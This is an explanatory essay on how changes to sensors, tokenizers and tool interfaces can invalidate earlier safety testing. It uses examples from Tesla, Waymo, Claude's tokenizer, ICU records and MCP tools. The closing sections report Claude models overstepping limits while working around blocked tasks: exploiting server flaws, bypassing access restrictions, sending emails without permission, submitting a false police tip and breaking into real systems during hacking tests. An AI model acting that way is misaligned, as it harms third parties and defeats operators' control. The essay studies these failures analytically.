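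The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Just Auto reports that Tesla introduced this software as part of the move away from radar. It also reports nine incidents, one of them fatal and two others with injuries, and six more crashes under review. The fatal crash occurred in November 2023. Electrek, which is critical of Tesla's decision, reports that the company began developing a software update in June 2024, the day after it reported the crash to NHTSA.

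In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). It asked for any poor-visibility tests that Tesla ran before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between configurations. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The 2021 retests measured none of this. Tesla had already handed over an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA requested the tests and discussions behind it. Without the document's contents, the title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers had found. In August the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions, including those on the document and on the 2021 tests (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)).

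It remains uncertain whether radar would have prevented these crashes, because there are only nine and no matching figure for cars using radar. Radar might have helped because radio waves pass through fog and dust that block a camera's view. Musk argued for removing it, saying that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on, and a poor radar can make that choice worse. Krisher notes that Autopilot had trouble with fixed objects and crossing trailers when Teslas still had radar.

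Without radar as a partial backup, safety in fog depends more on the car detecting that its cameras are blinded and on the driver reacting in time. The detection software was a new safeguard that none of the old evidence covered.

### Waymo's sixth generation

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, changed far more of its hardware at once. Its fifth-generation cars, converted Jaguars, have 29 cameras, five lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) and six radars. In August 2024 Waymo presented a sixth generation, on a vehicle made by Zeekr, with 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and microphones to detect sirens. Not counting the microphones, the total fell from 40 sensors to 23.

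A car with fewer sensors can still detect as much. Waymo said that its new sensors were better and cheaper, had overlapping fields of view, and had a range of up to 500 metres. Unlike Tesla, it kept all three types of sensor, so if one type fails, two remain. Waymo said it had driven thousands of miles on real roads with the new set and millions in simulation. It expected to remove the human behind the wheel in about half the usual time because so much of its earlier experience would carry over. The announcement did not include detection rates for either generation or a standard that the new cars had to meet.

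Waymo's strong published safety record comes from its older hardware. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven through the end of January that year, with human driving in the same cities and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. They broke the results down by crash type and severity, not by sensor generation. None of the miles came from the sixth-generation cars, which still had people behind the wheel at that time.

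Separate crash rates for each generation of car will matter more as fleets mix old and new cars. Suppose the old cars drive 95 million miles with one injury crash per million miles, and the new ones drive 5 million with two per million. The combined rate is 1.05 per million, only 5% above the old cars' rate, although the new cars have injury crashes twice as often per mile. Companies must include the car's model when they report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can count crashes for each generation, but they also need each generation's mileage to calculate rates.

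### How far the old miles carry

Some of what Waymo learned on the old sensors should survive the change. Its engineers know which junctions cause trouble and how cyclists behave. The part of the software that plans a route around other road users works from a list of objects with positions and speeds, and if the new sensors produce an equally good list, the old evidence about planning still applies. (The Zeekr may also brake and turn differently from the Jaguar, so even this needs some checking.)

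Miles driven with the old sensors can't show that the car is as safe with the new ones. The new sensors may miss a low kerb that an extra camera used to cover, or collect dirt in a different place. A few thousand miles of driving with the new sensors are also unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If serious crashes happen once in 5 million miles and the new sensors make them ten times as likely, a car still has about a 90% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one.

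### Replaying and simulating drives

Developers fill part of this gap with log replay, in which they feed stored sensor data from a real drive into new software and compare its decisions with what happened. This works well when only the software changes. After a sensor change, the log still contains only what the old cameras recorded from their old positions, but the new software needs images from the new setup.

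Sensor simulation is meant to produce those images. UniSim, which researchers at the company Waabi and the University of Toronto presented in 2023, reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions, including its moving vehicles, and calculates what cameras and lidar would have recorded from other positions. A developer can use such a method to simulate what a new sensor set would have recorded on an old drive, including dangerous moments that a test car may not meet again for years. But a simulator cannot recover detail that the old sensors missed, and the accuracy of its fog and glare depends on its builders' assumptions. If the simulated lidar data is cleaner than the real data, the system may pass in simulation but miss objects on the road. Developers can check for this by driving with the new sensors, simulating the same drives, and comparing what the software detects in each.

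Replay is also limited, even with perfect sensor data, because a log contains only the situations that followed from the old car's actions. The car acts on the model's output, f(g(w)), and its action helps determine the next state of the road, w.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second recognises a stopped lorry 60 metres ahead and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It stops after 40 metres, 20 metres short of the lorry. A new sensor set recognises the lorry 1.5 seconds later. In the replay, the recorded car has already begun to slow by then, and it still stops 20 metres short whatever the new system decides. On the road, the new car would travel 30 metres before braking and hit the lorry at 10 metres per second, or about 22 mph. An engineer can find the delay in the replay and work out that the car would crash, but a check only of whether the new system braked would miss this.

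*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared driving models' errors on recorded data with how well the same models drove in a simulator. Two models with identical errors on the recordings could drive very differently. Choosing the recordings and the error measure carefully made the offline results much more informative, so replaying recordings is still worth doing, particularly to reject bad versions early.

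A closed-loop simulator, in which the car's actions do change the scene, would detect the collision with the lorry, but it also has to predict how other people respond. If a car brakes for a shadow, the danger depends on whether the driver behind is paying attention, and the original recording can't show that because the car never braked.

Developers can also mount both sensor sets on one car and record the same streets with each, giving them a paired test in real fog and glare. But only one set can be used to control the car at a time, so this test can't show how mistakes made with the other set would affect the drive. To learn that, developers eventually have to let the car drive using the new sensors, at first with a person ready to take over.

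## Language models: a new tokenizer

A language model receives its input through a tokenizer rather than a camera or radar. The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer that cuts most English text into more tokens than the old one did. Developers set many of their limits in tokens, so the same prompt may no longer fit.

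### How a tokenizer splits a word

Most large language models use byte-pair encoding, which began in the 1990s as a way to compress files. The program that builds the tokenizer starts with a large sample of text and a vocabulary of single characters or, more usually, bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Starting from bytes lets the tokenizer handle any script. The program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

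Suppose the sample contains only the words "at" (five times), "hat" (four times) and "that" (three times).

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token | "that" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | t + h + a + t |
| 1 | a + t | 12 | at | t + h + at |
| 2 | h + at | 7 | hat | t + hat |
| 3 | t + hat | 3 | that | that |

To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. The word "that" becomes one token with all three merges, but three tokens with only the first. "Chat", which isn't in the sample, becomes c + hat with all three merges and c + h + at with only the first.

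Real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Because merges are chosen by frequency, common words in the sample's main language tend to become single tokens, while rare words and words in other languages break into more pieces.

The model stores a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Pathology models compute similar lists for pieces of an image. If token number 5,000 is "hat" in one tokenizer and "scan" in another, a model trained with the first will read "scan" as "hat" when it is used with the second.

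Like the Sentinel-2 offset, a new tokenizer loses no information, because software can turn the token numbers back into the original text. But developers can't simply reverse the change in Opus 4.7, because Anthropic trained the model on the new tokens.

### How much the text grew

Anthropic's announcement *Claude Opus 4.7* says the same input can take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) measured a ratio of 1.46 on Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*. In June, his *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) added counts for four longer documents.

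| Text | Tokens, old tokenizer | Tokens, Opus 4.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 system prompt | 5,039 | 7,335 | 1.46 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 1.42 |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 1.33 |
| The same, Mandarin | 3,334 | 3,366 | 1.01 |
| A file of Python code | 44,014 | 56,118 | 1.28 |

The English version of the Declaration took 29% fewer tokens than the Mandarin version with the old tokenizer, but almost the same number with the new one.

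*opus 4.7* (2026), one person's test of 53 languages, found a similar pattern. Token counts did not change for Russian, Arabic, Hindi and several other languages, but they rose by 31% for English prose and 22% for source code. They rose by 51% for names that programmers write as one word, such as getUserByEmail. Its author suspects that Anthropic removed long English merges from the vocabulary, much as dropping the second and third merges lengthens "that" in the example above. The counts are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it on their own.

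OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models, and its *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports figures from that traffic. Prompts of more than 10,000 tokens grew by 32% to 34%, and smaller ones by 42% to 45%. OpenRouter did not compare identical texts, so a change in what people sent could account for some of the growth. Still, these figures and Willison's counts together suggest that developers should not treat 1.35 as a ceiling.

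The same change reached Anthropic's other models later. Sonnet 5 got a new tokenizer in June 2026, and Willison's counts for it are only five or six tokens below those for Opus 4.7 on all four documents, whether the document has 3,000 tokens or 56,000. This small, constant gap probably comes from fixed text around each request, so the tokenizer is almost certainly the same. Anthropic confirms that Haiku 5.5, released in October, shares the tokenizer of "Claude 4.7 and later models". Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 also kept it, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists no further change. A team that moved from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 in October therefore had to deal with the tokenizer change that Opus users had faced in April.

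### Limits that count tokens

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* tells developers that the new tokenizer requires no code changes. This is true in that their software keeps running, but the same page warns that the change affects anything they measure or budget in tokens.

The most obvious limit measured in tokens is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. If the new tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, a window of one million tokens holds only as much text as about 741,000 tokens did before.

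Developers also cap the length of each answer. Suppose a hospital uses a model to write discharge letters of about 1,800 tokens and sets a cap of 2,000. At a ratio of 1.3, the same letter takes 2,340 tokens, so the patient's copy is missing the last seventh, which may explain when to seek help. The model doesn't shorten the letter to fit because it isn't shown the cap, as Anthropic's *Migration guide* explains. Sonnet 5 also reasons before answering by default, unlike Sonnet 4.6, and that reasoning counts towards the cap.

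Many applications replace older messages in a long conversation with a summary once the token count reaches a trigger. If the new tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, a trigger of 100,000 tokens is reached by text that the old tokenizer counted as about 74,000. The model then works from a summary at a point where it still had the full text in earlier tests. Anthropic advises developers to allow more headroom in both output caps and these triggers.

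Some providers also let developers forbid a particular token, or make it more likely, by its ID number. In the "that" example, a developer might forbid the token for the whole word. After a switch to the tokenizer with one merge, the model could still write the word as t + h + at. Worse, the forbidden number might now belong to a harmless fragment, which the model could no longer use.

A new tokenizer may also affect a safety classifier, a separate program that screens text for harmful content. Suppose the classifier uses the main model's tokenizer and processes 512 tokens at a time. If the new tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, each 512-token window covers text that used to take about 379 tokens. If a request looks harmful only when two distant sentences are read together, those sentences may no longer fit in the same window. A classifier with its own tokenizer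 avoids this problem, so developers need to know which kind they have.

### A case file that no longer fits

Suppose a hospital gives a model a patient's case file of 160,000 tokens. The file opens with a page of safety instructions, including a rule that the model must never suggest a new dose without referring the question to a pharmacist. The model's context window is 200,000 tokens, the size Anthropic lists for Haiku 4.5, leaving 40,000 to spare.

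With a new tokenizer and a ratio of 1.35, the file takes 216,000 tokens, which is 16,000 over the limit before the model writes an answer. If the hospital's software drops the oldest text to fit, it removes the first 7% of the file, including the whole page of instructions. The model then never receives the rule about doses, even though the prompt in the hospital's records is unchanged. Software that drops the newest text instead would keep the rule but lose the latest test results, or perhaps the doctor's question.

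More generally, if the window holds L tokens and the ratio is r, a prompt that used to take n tokens no longer fits when

n > L / r

A 200,000-token window fits text of up to about 148,000 old tokens if the new tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many, or about 137,000 at Willison's ratio of 1.46. A Mandarin file of 160,000 old tokens would grow to only about 162,000 and still fit, so a developer who tested the upgrade on Mandarin files alone would find nothing wrong.

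Ordinary safety tests would probably miss the problem as well, because most of their prompts are short. A test prompt of 2,000 tokens grows to 2,700, which is still far below the limit, and the model follows the rule about doses every time.

Recent Claude models return a specific stop reason when they stop writing because the context window is full. This helps if the application checks for it, but not if the application has already trimmed the prompt to a length it calculated as safe. Some applications estimate the number of tokens from the number of characters, and Anthropic advises developers to retest these estimates. An application using the old estimate would count this file as 160,000 tokens and send it untrimmed.

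This is easier to check than a mammography threshold, because Anthropic offers a service that counts the tokens in a prompt without running the model. A hospital can use the service to count the tokens in its stored prompts under both tokenizers and list those that now exceed a limit. It can also change its software to always keep the instructions and trim only the file.

### What Anthropic retested

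Anthropic treated Opus 4.7 as a new model and evaluated it afresh. The model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, is 232 pages long. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a commentary on the card, the tests covered biological and chemical weapons, autonomy, hacking, refusals, political bias, election integrity, and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material.

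Opus 4.7's results were mostly close to those of Opus 4.6, with some better and some worse. Opus 4.7 refused 0.28% of harmless requests, down from 0.71%. Both models scored 96% on one hacking benchmark. Anthropic's announcement describes Opus 4.7 as more honest and better at resisting hidden instructions, but more inclined to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. Anthropic (2026) found that in longer conversations the model accepted innocent or professional explanations for a request more readily than Opus 4.6 did. In one test, it kept writing scenes about extremist recruitment because the user had presented them as fiction.

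None of these differences can be attributed to the tokenizer, because so much else changed in the same release. Opus 4.7 also follows instructions more literally, reasons for longer at high settings and accepts larger images. Anthropic's migration guide says that the tokenizer contributes to better performance on a wide range of tasks, but gives no figure. Outsiders can't measure this contribution by running the old model on the new tokens, because the old model has no embeddings for them.

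Languages could serve as a comparison, much as the Aberdeen researchers used the machine that kept its old software. Russian text takes as many tokens as before, while English text takes many more. If refusals had changed in English but not in Russian, the tokenizer would be a plausible cause. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.7 wrongly refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests in English, far fewer than in other languages, but the comparison would also require Opus 4.6's rates by language. Even then the evidence would be weak, since Anthropic may have trained the model differently in different languages.

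A cleaner approach is to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues did this for *TokSuite* (2025), training fourteen models with the same architecture, data and training budget. Training such a set of models at the size of Opus would be very expensive.

The missing attribution matters less to a hospital deciding whether to upgrade, because the hospital needs to know whether the new model and tokenizer work safely together. Anthropic tested them together, but not inside the hospital's software, with its caps, triggers and trimming rules. The company recommends that developers measure the change in token use on their own traffic.

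The effect on length is the exception, because anyone can isolate it by counting the tokens each tokenizer produces for the same text. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026), which compares Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 on 150 agent tasks, opens with a scenario in which an agent uses 12 times as many tokens after an upgrade. A tokenizer that adds about 30% would explain very little of that increase. Nearly all of it would have to come from the new model reasoning, writing or repeating steps more than the old one.

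### Giving an existing model a new tokenizer

Developers can also transplant a new tokenizer onto an existing model, usually to serve a language or subject whose text the old tokenizer splits into too many tokens. Most of the model stays the same, so they can run a paired test, giving the model the same questions before and after the transplant.

The difficult part is supplying embeddings for tokens the model lacks. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, estimate them using a second model, the donor, which already uses the new tokenizer. Suppose the new token is "chat", and both models have the tokens "talk" and "message". If the donor's embedding for "chat" is close to 0.6 times its embedding for "talk" plus 0.4 times its embedding for "message", the method combines the existing model's embeddings for "talk" and "message"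 in the same proportions. It does this for every missing token, without training.

In tests on two pairs of models, the method preserved the original model's performance better than the other training-free methods compared. Mathematics remained a problem when the tokenizers split numbers differently. One tokenizer might split 12345 into 123 and 45, and another into five single digits. A model that learned arithmetic on single digits hasn't been trained to use blocks of three. An average over many benchmarks could hide this loss in mathematics performance.

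A paired test of a transplant doesn't quite isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because a drop in performance may come from poor embeddings, which more training can improve. In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024), Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić used a separate network to predict the new embeddings and found that training on fewer than a billion further tokens could quickly close the remaining gap. But that training also changes the rest of the model, so the final comparison mixes the effects of the new tokenizer and the extra training. Developers can partly separate these effects by testing both before and after the extra training.

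Another kind of experiment leaves the model unchanged. A tokenizer always splits a given text in one way, but its vocabulary usually allows others. In the example above, the tokenizer with three merges produces "that" as a single token, although t + hat spells the same word. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 benchmarks with text split in such alternative ways. Models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their original performance when the splits were random, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token.

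The models handled unusual splits better than one might expect, given that they had never trained on them. Stronger models tended to do better. Some unusual splits even improved performance. Grouping digits from the right, so that 12345 becomes 12 and 345, improved arithmetic on large numbers by 33%. These results suggest that a capable model can remain usable after a modest change in how text is split. However, the tested models kept their vocabulary and its embeddings, which a new tokenizer replaces.

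Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to refusals. Security researchers have found that splitting text into tokens in unusual ways can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer who transplants a tokenizer should therefore compare refusals directly, using the same harmful and harmless requests before and after the change. The comparison has to cover each language separately, since a new vocabulary may change how almost every English sentence is split but leave Russian unaffected.

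## Changed tools, APIs and data fields

A model trained with one tokenizer can't correctly process token numbers from another, and new field numbers in a database can cause the same problem. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced CareVue, the record system in its intensive care units, with MetaVision. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045, and the other measurements got new numbers too.

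Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect on models that predict deaths in intensive care. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 stays between 2001 and 2012, including 181 kinds of laboratory result and vital sign. For each year from 2003 onward, they trained models on all the earlier years and tested them on that year. They did this once with raw item numbers and once after experts had grouped the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts, so that items 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate".

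| Model | Average AUC, raw items | Average AUC, clinical concepts | Largest AUC drop, raw items | Largest AUC drop, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The largest drop is the gap between the first test year and the worst later year. With raw items, performance fell rapidly in 2008. Of the four models, the random forest fell the most with raw items, and the often-quoted drop of 0.29 is its result. The grouping reduced that drop to 0.06.

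The models kept producing a score for every patient after the switch. An empty heart-rate field caused no error because the researchers had a standard way of filling gaps. Staff don't take every measurement every hour, so more than 90% of the raw hourly values were missing even in normal use.

Both versions of the data cover the same patients in the same years, so a change in the patients or their care can't explain why the models did so much worse on the raw version. The experts' grouping also merges different ways of measuring the same thing, such as three blood glucose tests, which may help even without a new record system. With yearly retraining, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of MetaVision data. Software that grouped the items by their descriptions helped two of the four models somewhat, but the experts' grouping worked better.

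An ordinary test would have missed much of this. When Nestor and colleagues mixed the years before splitting the data into training and test sets, the random forest's AUC on raw items was 0.82, because the model had trained on records from both systems.

### How a language model calls a tool

A language model produces only text, so it needs another program to look up a record or send a message. Developers call this program the harness. It works in a cycle:

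1. The harness puts each tool's schema into the prompt, along with the user's request.
2. The model writes a call, which consists of a tool's name and a value for each parameter it wants to set.
3. The harness checks the call and runs the tool, often through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that another company's software accepts.
4. The harness adds the tool's output to the prompt as text. The model then writes another call or answers the user.

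A tool's schema and output are both inputs to the system, and the tool call is the system's action. Each output goes into the next prompt, so a change in one tool can alter every later step of a task.

Many developers now connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The harness fetches tool schemas from a program called an MCP server, which offers the tools. The protocol has dated versions, such as 2025-06-18, which set the format of messages between the harness and the server but not what each tool does. A server's owner can therefore change a tool's default or rewrite its description while both programs stay on the same protocol version.

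Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. In a separate group of remotely hosted servers, checked weekly for three months, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

### Loud and silent failures

A change in a tool's interface can cause a loud failure, which ordinary software can detect, for example because a tool rejects a call. It can also cause a silent failure, in which everything appears to run normally.

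| Change | Example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed parameter | "patient_id" becomes "person_id" | Loud if the tool rejects the old name, silent if it ignores it |
| New default | A search covers one year instead of all years | Silent |
| New unit | Weight in pounds instead of kilograms | Silent unless the value is impossible |
| Reworded description | "Finds patients" becomes "Finds current patients" | Silent |
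| New error message | An empty list replaces "database unavailable" | Silent |
| Wider permissions | A tool that could only read files can now delete them | Silent until the model deletes something |
| Live service replaces test service | Orders go to a real pharmacy | Silent |

A check for impossible values gives little protection against a change of units. If a tool switches from kilograms to pounds, it will report a 70-kilogram person's weight as 154. A model that still treats the figure as kilograms will calculate a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram as 154 milligrams instead of 70. The value passes the check because some people do weigh 154 kilograms.

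The new error message in the table could be as dangerous. A model that receives "database unavailable" can try again or report to the doctor that it couldn't check for allergies. If it receives an empty list instead, it may report that the patient has no allergies.

*Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a paper on repairing code after API changes, cites an experiment by Kraishan that deliberately introduced faults into tools. In the experiment, agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

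### From "draft" to "send"

Suppose a clinic uses a model to write appointment letters with a tool called create_message. The tool requires a recipient and a text, and has an optional parameter, mode, which can be "draft" or "send" and defaults to "draft". The model leaves mode out because the clinic wants drafts.

The clinic tests the system on 200 letters. Ten have a wrong date or recipient, but staff read every draft and correct the mistakes, so no patient receives a wrong letter. The tool's maker then changes the default to "send". For the next 200 letters, the model writes the same kinds of calls with the same error rate, and the tool still returns "OK", but ten patients receive wrong letters.

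The model's accuracy is 95% both before and after the change, so a test that compares its calls with the correct calls would show no difference. But checking the clinic's outbox would reveal the problem after a single letter.

If the schema lists the default, the new prompt contains the word "send", and a careful model might notice this and set mode to "draft" explicitly. If the default exists only in the tool's code, the prompt is identical and no model could notice the change.

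The change also makes retries risky. Many harnesses repeat a call when the connection drops. Before the change, a repeated call might leave a duplicate draft for staff to delete, but afterwards the patient may receive the letter twice.

### Experiments on changing tools

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured how well models handle changed interfaces. In two benchmarks, they renamed parameters, added outdated examples to descriptions and added tools with similar descriptions, without changing what the original tools did. One benchmark had 300 requests spread over conversations, and the other had 200 single requests. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

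The altered interfaces led to errors on 67 requests that the model had previously handled correctly, 22 in the first benchmark and 45 in the second. A program that checked each call against the schema could detect 65 of the 67. In a separate analysis on the first benchmark, the extra tools caused most of the errors, and new descriptions or parameter names caused fewer on their own.

So nearly all the new failures were loud, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested only changes that preserved the tools' meaning, so they didn't test a new unit or a new default. They also compared their changes with 11 real ones from the changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six matched directly, three were close, and two were larger restructurings that the experiment didn't cover.

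Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 201 longer tasks, using 123 MCP servers. The average task needed about four tool calls, and the model had about 26 tools to choose from. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the tools in up to five rounds, under instructions to keep their original functions working. Another model then scored each attempt from 1 to 10.

Scores fell for nine of the 12 models after five rounds. The other three started with middling or low scores, which rose slightly. Liu and colleagues also ran three of the strongest models on real past versions of some servers.

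| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes | Real servers, current version | Real servers, past version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

GPT-5.4 lost 13.7% of its score, Sonnet 4.6 lost 14.4% and Opus 4.6 lost 5.3%. The smaller loss for Opus suggests that some models are much more robust than others. These three models are no longer the strongest available.

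The failures in this experiment were mostly silent. Malformed calls and wrong tool choices did not become significantly more common, but errors in planning and in interpreting tool outputs each rose by about a third. The two experiments' results are compatible, because a small model making one call can easily get a parameter name wrong, while a stronger model on a long task tends to write valid calls in an unhelpful order.

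One task asked for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, the model searched for tickets between the two cities and found them all. The new description of one parameter included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The model looked up the codes, searched between just one station in each city, and missed the other trains. Its score dropped from 10 to 5, although every call was valid.

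Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, compared with 0.81 for updating a tool's description and 0.13 for removing a tool. Extra tools also harmed performance in the other experiment. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work by Faghih and others in which small edits to descriptions greatly changed which tools models selected. A new tool or a clearer description may therefore be riskier than removing a tool, even if a developer considers it harmless.

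It is less certain that updates in general make tools worse for models. Liu and colleagues present the results from the real servers as confirmation, but models scored lower with the past versions of those servers. If Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the current versions, the result may only show that models do better with the tools a task was written for. The main experiment has a similar bias, because they kept only tasks that were solvable with the original tools. That bias matters less to a developer whose own prompts and workflows also suit the old tools.

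Real updates often affect several tools at once. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, built a benchmark for such updates in online shopping and airline booking. When they add or remove a capability, their method updates the tools, schemas and data together. A test that changes one tool at a time could miss failures that occur when, for example, the booking and refund tools both get a new field.

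Researchers can isolate the effect of a schema by leaving the real tools unchanged and putting a translating program in front of them. In the design described in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), the model receives a rewritten schema, and the program converts each call back to the original form before running it. Any difference in results then comes from how the interface looks to the model. The program drops invalid calls without an error message, so the design is stricter than the many real harnesses that let the model try again.

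### The surrounding software

A harness that lets the model correct its mistakes can change a benchmark score as much as a new model might. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a program that checks each call and, if it is invalid, lists the errors and asks the model to correct them. With the altered interfaces and the same model, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the conversations and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the single requests. In separate runs, asking the model again without listing the errors gave 72.7% on the conversations and 61.0% on the single requests.

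About a third of the improvement on the conversations came from requests the model had got wrong even with the original interface, so the repaired system did better than the original had before any change. A better harness released together with a new interface can hide the harm the interface does, just as a new model can.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, giving GPT-5.4 a memory module raised its score on the changed tools from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. They didn't report the module's effect on the original tools, so the module may have helped with the tasks in general rather than with the changes.

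Agents that store successful calls for reuse can also run into trouble after a change. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that these records become invalid when an API changes, and that developers rarely check them against the current schema. In the clinic, a stored note that create_message is safe to call without a mode would become wrong when the default changed.

A hospital that buys a well-tested model but writes its own harness has changed the input path, even if every tool is the same.

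### From chat to actions

Developers have tested refusals in chat for longer than they have tested agents, but the chat results may not carry over to agents. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that new tests in a risk assessment Anthropic published in February 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. NDTV also reports that Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission.

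NDTV gives no refusal rates for the same requests in chat, so its report doesn't show how much of the problem came from the tools. Some of it could have come from the new tests being harder.

A model can cause more harm when it gains tools, even if its refusal rate stays the same. Suppose it refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests both in chat and with tools. In chat, it gives effective help with 20% of the other 50, which leads to 10 harmful results. With tools, it can carry out the steps itself and succeeds on 60% of those 50 requests, which leads to 30.

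Refusal tests also don't cover harm that nobody asked for, such as an email sent without permission. The risk of such harm grows with the number of calls in a task, so an agent that passes a test of single calls could still be unsafe for a long task. If an agent did something it shouldn't in 0.5% of its calls, and the errors were independent, about 9.5% of 20-call tasks would include at least one error.

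### Practice forms and real forms

Many tests of agents use a simulated service, where a submitted form never reaches a real recipient, but some use the real internet. Park (2026), in a Korean summary of Anthropic's findings, explains that web-search benchmarks had usually used the real internet because nobody can realistically simulate a search for obscure information. Developers also have to run these benchmarks the same way to compare models.

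On 9 October 2026, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites and servers:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- getting around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token
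- using link-shortening services to avoid a limit in a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, though some involved government websites.

Most of these cases followed a pattern the company calls persistence, in which Claude can't finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, according to Park, a practice form would not open, so the model used the real one. In another, a model doing a scientific analysis got an error from a university's public tool and used a flaw in the university's software to run the calculation. The live internet gave the models these other routes, whereas a simulation contains only the sites its designers built, and a model in one with no working alternative would have had to stop or fail.

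In the best-known case, Anthropic was running a routine test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a made-up tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found that their system had marked it as spam.

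Fortune also reports a case that closely resembles the invented clinic. A model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. This would only have been a failed test on a simulated website, but the site was live, so somebody at the agency could have acted on the forms.

These cases show that a test can harm third parties, and that designers of simulations may leave out the dead ends that provoke this behaviour. They don't show that live access makes models behave worse, because Anthropic did not compare the same tasks on live and simulated sites. A few examples from tasks that it may run thousands of times also can't establish how often the behaviour occurs.

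The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate may be much lower for ordinary tasks with the safeguards on.

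Operators can also replace a test service with a live one by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four hacking tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error gave the models access to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Even the people running the tests did not notice this change, which is the last row of the table of changes. Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 test records, but that search missed some other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records.

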